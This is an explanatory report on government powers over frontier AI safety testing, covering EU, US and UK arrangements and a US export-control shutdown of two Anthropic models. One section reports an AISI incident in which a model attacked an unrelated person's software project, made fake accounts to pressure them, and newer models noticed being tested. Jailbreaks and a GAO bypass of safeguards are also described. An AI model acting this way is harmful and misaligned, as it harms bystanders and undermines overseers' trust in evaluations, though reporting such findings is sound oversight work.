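# What governments can do when they find an AI company's safety test results inadequate

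## What are government reviewers looking at, and what can "inadequate" mean?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, test them for danger before release. They check, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Governments increasingly ask to see the results or to run their own tests, and a handful of public bodies now do this work. Their powers to respond to bad or flimsy results vary greatly by country, from taking a model off the market to doing little more than asking questions.

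### What a developer hands over

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A capability test might ask the model laboratory questions and compare its score with that of trained biologists. To test behaviour, researchers might place the model in a simulated office and watch whether it deceives its supervisor. To test safeguards, people try to talk the model out of its refusals or get past the filters on its output, which is called red-teaming. Some developers also run uplift studies, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another without.

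The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists in detail what reviewers should receive. Independent experts drafted this voluntary document to give developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must contain all evaluation results that bear on the model's large-scale risks. It must also explain how the testers scored each test and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability (elicitation). For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for many more. These samples matter because a reviewer can tell little from a score of zero without seeing what the testers typed.

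Along with the results, the developer provides a risk assessment, which estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The Code allows this estimate to be anything from a single word such as "moderate" to a probability range paired with a sum in euros. The developer then explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what changes would make that explanation no longer hold.

A safety framework is the company's standing policy that applies across its models. It describes how the company will look for severe risks, which findings call for stronger protections, and who decides. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, defines as points where a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company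 policies it compared. Each company writes its own framework, so a reviewer comparing two of them cannot assume that "high risk" means the same thing in both.

The developer may also give reviewers the model itself. In the United States, these reviewers work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what the model can do, not only what its filters allow. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests frontier models, but it has no statutory powers over the companies that make them.

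These are small organisations. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

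### An invented case

Suppose a developer about to release a new model reports to the government that 300 attempts to get dangerous biological help from the model all failed. The reviewers ask for samples and find that nearly all the attempts were plain requests, typed once, by people with no training in biology who gave up at the first refusal. Nobody split the question into harmless-looking parts, presented it as fiction, or tried retraining the model to stop refusing.

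The reviewers believe a determined misuser would try all of this. They object that 300 refusals of this kind give the developer no good reason to call the model safe, though they do not know that it is dangerous. This objection is separate from the question of how much 300 clean tries can prove statistically.

### Four ways to fall short

In the case as first told, the report is complete and honest, but the tests are too weak to support the conclusion. Small changes to the case would change the complaint. If the developer had never run the biology tests, or had never sent the results, the results would be missing. If it had made 340 attempts, got dangerous help in 40 and reported only the other 300, the results would be misleading, even though every sentence about those 300 was true. If skilled red-teamers had obtained usable help in 60 of 300 attempts, and the developer had reported this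 openly but still proposed to release the model, the tests would be sound but the risk would be too high.

Weak testing is probably the most common complaint reviewers will have, because a developer can test poorly without any bad intent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, so a company could truthfully report only the more favorable result. Even careful tests have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that some failures of AI agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may show up only in real use.

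Yet a law may penalize missing and misleading results but not weak tests or alarming results. Part of the reason is practical. Whether a company missed a deadline or hid a result is a question of fact, which a court can settle from the company's records without expertise in biology. But an official needs some standard for a strong test before she can call one weak, and the law must already set a limit on risk before she can call a risk excessive.

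Legislators have been reluctant to write one while the technology moves so fast. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench the wrong policies while waiting leaves people exposed. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, responds by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. It is a pared-down successor to a bill that the governor vetoed (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The EU Code demands much more of the tests, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. But the Code also has each company set and apply its own criteria for acceptable risk.

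A law that requires only honesty lets a company comply by running weak tests and reporting the results truthfully. If the company tests more rigorously and finds a problem, it creates a record that others can use against it. Honesty can also be hard to check. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

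Defenders of the narrower kind of law can reply that penalizing companies for alarming results would make things worse, because the easiest way to avoid such results is not to look for them. That seems right about fines, but it is a much weaker argument against letting a reviewer order better tests.

The complaints also overlap. Suppose the developer in the invented case had written that its model "cannot" assist with biological weapons. A reviewer with power only over misleading statements might challenge that claim, and through it the weak testing behind it. Whether this works depends on the wording of the law. A developer that has signed the EU Code is more open to challenge. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's safety text, includes a promise that testers will at least match the elicitation skill of the relevant misusers. Three hundred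 plain requests from people who gave up at once would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

### The powers, from mildest to harshest

| Power | What it does | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | The developer may answer or decline | Who made the attempts, and how? |
| Compel documents | Refusing becomes a breach in itself | The developer hands over logs of all 300 attempts |
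| Order new tests | The developer must repeat or extend its work | Skilled attackers try again |
| Run the government's own tests | Officials or their contractors test the model | Reviewers make their own attempts |
| Publish a finding | Customers, investors and the press learn the reviewer's opinion | A notice says the tests do not support the safety claim |
| Fine | The company pays a civil penalty, which needs no criminal conviction | The developer pays, if weak testing breaks a rule |
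| Corrective order | A binding instruction to fix a stated problem | The developer must add a biology filter by a set date |
| Suspend | An emergency order halts or restricts the model for a time because of imminent danger | The model goes offline while testing continues |
| Block | The developer may not release the model | Release waits for better evidence |
| Recall or withdrawal | The developer removes a model already on the market | Customers lose access |

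The table's order is rough. A published finding could hurt a company about to sell shares far more than a fine would. A fine also leaves the model unchanged, while a corrective order may cost the company less and change more. For the 300 attempts, the most useful powers are in the upper half of the table, because new tests by the developer or the government would show whether the model can help make a weapon, which nobody knows yet. Suspending the model might be justified in the meantime, but it would not answer that question.

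Recall also has a physical limit. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), no order to the developer will retrieve those copies.

Government bodies differ in which of these steps they can take. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, can test AI systems and publish the results, but it cannot order companies to fix the problems it finds. In November 2026 it reported that its investigators had got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and produced plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). The platforms were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks,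 GAO finds*). The finding shows that the safeguards failed against these investigators, but not whether the companies had tested too weakly or had known of the gap and released the platforms anyway.

The European Commission is near the other extreme. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It began with formal requests for information, which the AI Office first sent on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By September a Commission spokesman was saying that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

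These powers are of little use if serious findings never leave the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a developer's agreement with outside evaluators of its practices should specify in advance when they may report a serious finding outside the company and which body would receive it.

### What happens if the reviewer says nothing

Every review system also has a default rule that determines whether the developer may release the model if the reviewer has not responded by the deadline. Under pre-market approval, a product may not go on sale until a regulator approves it. Most of the arrangements that now cover frontier models in the United States and Europe instead allow release if the reviewer has not responded by then.

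The EU Code favours release by default. A signatory must give the AI Office its model report by the day the model goes on the market, but need not wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days later. The company must still send an interim report without delay, but this need only cover its reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. In the invented case, the reviewers could read why the developer thinks its model is safe three weeks before they see a sample of the 300 attempts. The Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. If the AI Office spent that long on its own evaluation after receiving the full report, the model would have been on the market for seven weeks before the reviewers had results.

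The American federal arrangement starts earlier but has the same default. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, says it stops short of licensing, and warns that the window may be too short to identify the risks.

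If developers can release a model by default, officials must notice the weakness, gather evidence and justify an order, all while people are using the model. Requiring approval before release shifts the work to the developer, which has to persuade someone before it can earn anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines an approval system in which regulators could eventually authorise the release of high-risk models. If the tests did not show acceptable safety, regulators could first require more tests or stronger safeguards. Under that system, reviewers could respond to the 300 attempts by asking for better ones, and the model would stay unreleased until the developer provided them.

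This is why the default can matter as much as the list of powers. If a reviewer has the authority to block a model but too few people to examine it in time, the model is released anyway. Under a rule that requires approval before release, the same shortage would delay models that nobody objects to, along with whatever good they would have done. Either failure is easy to imagine with 36 evaluators.

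## What can reviewers do when testing is voluntary or the law only requires a report?

In the United States, a presidential order required the largest developers to report their test results from late 2023 to January 2025. Since then, federal reviewers have depended mostly on developers' consent. Neither arrangement by itself let reviewers change or hold back a model because of bad results. British reviewers also depend on consent, though they have recently published more of their findings.

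### A duty to report, with no power to act

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Part of it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Biden told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from any company developing a model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, how the model had performed in red-team tests and what they had done about any problems.

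The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, including biological weapons, but a company that had done none had no results to report.

Under section 705 of the Act, anyone who wilfully fails to supply required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, though an executive might take the prison term seriously. But prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was deliberate, and an honest report of terrible results would not break the law. If the developer in the invented case had reported that skilled red-teamers got usable biological help in 60 of 300 attempts, it would have done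 everything the order required. The order gave Commerce no authority to demand further tests, require a safeguard or delay the release.

Rules like these create a reporting-only regime, in which developers must submit or publish results but the reviewer has no power to act on them. Commerce could not easily make the results public either, because Section 705 bars officials from disclosing information a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

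Even the duty to report had a shaky legal basis. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that officials normally use the Act's information power to inspect companies' books and records for weak points in supply chains, and that forcing a developer to hand over a model is not a neat fit for that power. A written report of test results is closer to the traditional use, so their objection applies less strongly to Biden's order than it would to compulsory government testing. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

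### Testing by agreement

CAISI's testing agreements continued after the order ended because they never depended on it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024, and both partnerships continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI may test the companies' models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from other agencies can take part.

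NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements," so an evaluator who finds a flaw tells the developer, and the developer decides what to do. The Congressional Research Service says the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for publishing test results.

Voluntary testing can work well. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But this was an easy case because OpenAI wanted to know about the flaws, could fix them quickly, and didn't have to give up a launch. An evaluator who thinks a product should wait for months while competitors ship theirs has to persuade the company to act against its own commercial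 interest.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary scheme alongside CAISI's agreements, led by the security agencies. Under the full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government the 30-day early access and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

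The order has no provision for bad test results. Under section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This restriction covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. The administration used one of those laws the same month, when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models through an export-control directive.

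The order's test also measures only hacking ability. The worry in the invented case is biology, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might never count as covered. CAISI could still test it under its own agreements, but it would have no more power to act on the results.

Officials may have gained more influence through the choice of early users than through testing. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. If CNBC's sources are right, a reviewer with doubts about a model could at least keep the first group of users small. But that would not give officials a say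 over general release, and the order gives them no power to insist on a say over either stage.

### The unpublished framework

The order left the working details to a framework due by 1 August. According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, an official said on 3 August that the framework was ready, but did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what it would measure. The next day the White House went through the framework with a group of companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among them.

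Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the models and calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, and no single office is in charge. The officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they plan to release.

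Testing a near-final version makes sense because results from an early one may not apply to what the public gets. But it also means reviewers find problems close to launch, when the company has the most to lose from a delay. If no single office runs the review, it is unclear who would press the company to wait.

The framework leaves out open models, for which review before release matters most because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. This omission may matter less in practice than it seems, because a Chinese developer has little reason to volunteer for an American security review. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

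Critics first objected to the secrecy of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who criticised "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy favours the biggest developers, who have seen the rules, over smaller and open-source companies, most of which have not. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published it as of 10 September.

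There is a decent argument for classifying the hacking test, as the order does, because a developer that knew it in detail could train its model to score just below the threshold. That argument does not apply to the procedures for confidentiality, access and follow-up. The order does not classify the framework, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official saying that being unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". As a result, when a company announces that the government has reviewed its model, customers cannot tell what the reviewers looked for or whether they were satisfied.

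After further reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump called on the leading companies in September to accept a voluntary safety pact built on "tremendous self-policing". According to ABC News, his administration had not explained by early November how it would monitor compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

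### Britain's institute finds serious misconduct

AISI is part of the UK government's technology department and is not a regulator. Developers let it test their models voluntarily. It cannot require them to hand over a model, or order changes to one it has tested. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July, but it had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of 2025.

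In July 2026, AISI encountered a clear case of bad behaviour while testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project run by someone unconnected to the test, and created fake accounts to pressure that person. AISI said that no harm resulted.

The institute then investigated and published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario but told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. Anthropic published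 its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The fact-finding went well. The public learned what the model had done, and Anthropic did not dispute how bad it was. AISI was also candid about its own test, even though it reflected poorly on the institute that the set-up had let the model reach a stranger's project. But any changes Anthropic made were voluntary. If it had replied that the test conditions were artificial and changed nothing, AISI could have published again or asked ministers to find another power to use.

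This is a single, favourable case. Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes safety seriously, so ignoring the report would have badly damaged its reputation. A developer with less of a reputation to protect might have ignored the report or stopped giving AISI its models.

### What influence is left

Reviewers without legal powers can apply the most pressure by publishing their findings. Publication works when the reviewer is credible, the findings name the model, and customers or investors can still change their minds. It can also help a developer. When Anthropic held back an earlier Mythos model in the spring of 2026 because of its hacking ability, some people dismissed the decision as a publicity move. AISI's tests then showed that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours, as Ball and Frazier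 recount.

CAISI has largely lost the option of publishing its findings. In June 2026 administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo. NIST still published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July, but that model came from a Chinese company. More recently, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that findings might now be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

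A reviewer who cannot publish can still warn other parts of government. Ball and Frazier sketch how this might work for hacking. CAISI would tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, that a forthcoming model endangers hospitals or power companies. If CISA judged a serious incident imminent, it could draw on an emergency fund to help likely victims find and patch their weaknesses. The model would still come out on schedule, but those victims would be better prepared. The plan makes sense when people can repair the vulnerable software in a few weeks. There is no comparable fix for a pathogen, so the invented developer's reviewers would gain much less from the warning.

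The government can also refuse to buy a company's AI systems. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement, according to NIST. Unlike a voluntary reviewer, a buyer can make better tests a condition of the contract and turn the company down without proving that anyone broke a law. This puts pressure on the company when the contract is large or when other customers copy the government's choice.

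Advice against buying a model has less force when the government badly wants it. Early in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", not because of any test result. Within months the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's newest models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that in June Trump also directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A safety reviewer who advised against buying the best model on the market would be contradicting that directive.

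Reviewers can also rely on developers' goodwill. Ball and Frazier expect developers to cooperate partly because none wants to be the company that skipped federal testing just before a wave of cyberattacks, and partly because cooperation may keep compulsory rules away. The second motive depends on developers believing that the government might impose such rules. When the White House asked OpenAI in June to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, the company agreed to release it in stages, but the government had just forced Anthropic to suspend its models, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. That makes it hard to say how much of OpenAI's agreement was goodwill.

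A reviewer that relies on developers' goodwill for access also has a reason to go easy on them, because a company that feels badly treated can decline the next test. A regulator that can compel access has less need to worry about this.

### When the developer lies

Prosecution for false statements is the only hard sanction available in a voluntary scheme. Section 1001 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. An individual faces up to five years in prison, and a company can be fined $500,000, or more if the crime brought in or cost others a larger sum. The law applies even to voluntary answers. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a person who thinks the government has no right to ask a question may refuse to answer it, but may not lie.

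A developer that had made 340 attempts to get biological help, succeeded in 40 and told CAISI that every attempt had failed could be prosecuted, even if the testing scheme was voluntary. Prosecution would be harder if the developer accurately described the 300 failed attempts and never mentioned the other 40. Section 1001 also covers concealment, but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) the federal appeals court in Washington threw out concealment convictions because the defendant, an official who had asked for ethics advice, had no legal duty to disclose the facts he left out. The developer's lawyers would cite that ruling and would also argue that its statements were literally true, which several appeals courts accept as a defence to a charge of making a false statement.

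A reporting law can help prosecutors even though its own fines are small, because it creates a duty to disclose. Biden's order required a company to report its red-team results, so leaving out the 40 successes could have counted as concealing something it had to disclose. In a voluntary scheme, prosecutors would need another source for that duty. A testing agreement that required the developer to hand over every result might provide one, though a court could decide that a promise in an agreement is not enough.

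None of this applies to the invented case as first described, in which the developer reports its 300 feeble attempts truthfully. Even if the developer adds that the model "cannot" help with biological weapons, prosecutors would have to show that it knew the claim was false, and a company that tested so weakly may well believe it. The reviewers can ask for better tests. If the developer gives them the model, the most useful thing they can do is have their own skilled attackers test it. If the developer refuses and releases the model anyway, neither CAISI's agreements nor AISI's position lets them stop the release.

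## How did the United States halt a released model without a licensing law?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which explicitly did not create a licensing requirement for frontier models. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two of the world's most capable models. The department had no AI law to rely on, so it used export-control law, which governs what American companies send abroad.

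### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using its models in defensive cybersecurity.

The government had seen Fable 5 before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic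 models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told federal officials about it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

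At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

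Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

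### How serious was the flaw?

Both sides agree that a user could prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known.

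In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model the company tested on the same task could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Although Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

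The government published no evidence of its own with the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that handles export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic says CAISI tested the original safeguards and the replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but they leave it unclear which test result, if any, justified a worldwide shutdown.

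The complaint also differed from the one in the invented case. Officials thought a specific finding by another company's researchers made the risk too high. Nobody accused Anthropic of hiding results or running 300 weak tests.

### What Anthropic changed

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

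Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials will be able to test the safeguards as well as the models. The company will also tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. None of these promises gives the government a right to refuse a release, though in his letter of 26 June Lutnick also mentions an unexplained commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases".

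The most useful product of the dispute may be a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion, but in June officials and the company had no agreed way to settle that.

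### How an "is-informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Companies can usually look up whether a product needs an export licence. With an is-informed letter, BIS instead tells one company privately that it needs a licence for particular transactions, starting immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of this letter was unprecedented.

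Under the rule Lutnick cited, BIS may require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or a few other countries. Yet his letter covered foreigners from every country, including close allies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Commerce also has is-informed powers over exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, which would better fit the biology worry in the invented case.

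Lutnick also relied on a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the law sets out for identifying such technologies. Kessler later said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments.

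The order applied to foreign nationals because it relied on export law. That law covers sending items out of the country and, under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. A foreign person is roughly someone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. Lutnick could therefore bar a French engineer in San Francisco from using Fable 5, but he had no power under this law to bar an American colleague. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users.

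### Is using a chatbot an export?

The letter is legally weak because a person who uses a model receives its answers, not the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks export law fits the model's weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. A control limited to the weights would have affected only foreign employees with access to them, perhaps including the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

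Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use a restricted hacking tool. That could justify blocking those answers. Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block such answers to justify cutting off every foreign user, so the dispute would again depend on the evidence about the flaw.

Treating all use of the model as an export is harder to defend. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and that in 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could respond that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities by training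 their own models on its answers (distillation). But the deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein nevertheless calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible", but Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". The Harvard essay makes the stronger case on the text of the rules, but a company with ninety minutes to comply cannot wait for a court ruling.

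### Could it reach a model sold only to Americans?

Suppose a developer offered its model only to US citizens inside the country, checked their passports, kept the weights on American servers and let only citizens work on them. Because nothing would go abroad or to a foreign person, an is-informed letter would have no export to restrict, however dangerous the model was, and an American trying to make a pathogen could keep using it.

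Few developers could take this option. They would lose their foreign customers and much of their research staff, and they would have to know who was using every product built on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that foreign nationals may reach a model indirectly, through coding tools or automated systems that pass requests to it. A company selling to the public may therefore have to cut off everyone to comply with a rule about foreigners. If developers build reliable nationality checks, though, American users might keep their access after the next letter.

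The power is weaker still against open-weight models, because the export rules exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. The Harvard essay considers this exemption a plausible defence even for Anthropic, and it would be much stronger for a developer that had put its weights online. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) observes that action after release may not succeed anyway.

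### Penalties and courts

Lutnick warned Anthropic of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The government can impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more. A company with millions of foreign users could commit many violations in one evening. These penalties are a much more serious threat than the $10,000 maximum behind Biden's reporting order.

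A company that disagrees has little recourse. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and comment, and from the provisions under which courts strike down agency decisions as arbitrary. A challenger can still argue that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution. So a judge might well decide whether chatbot access is an export, but would have much less room to consider the main question in a dispute about test results, which is whether Amazon's finding was serious enough to justify the order.

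Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond what the export-control act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what Legion wanted the court to undo.

### Pressure without an order

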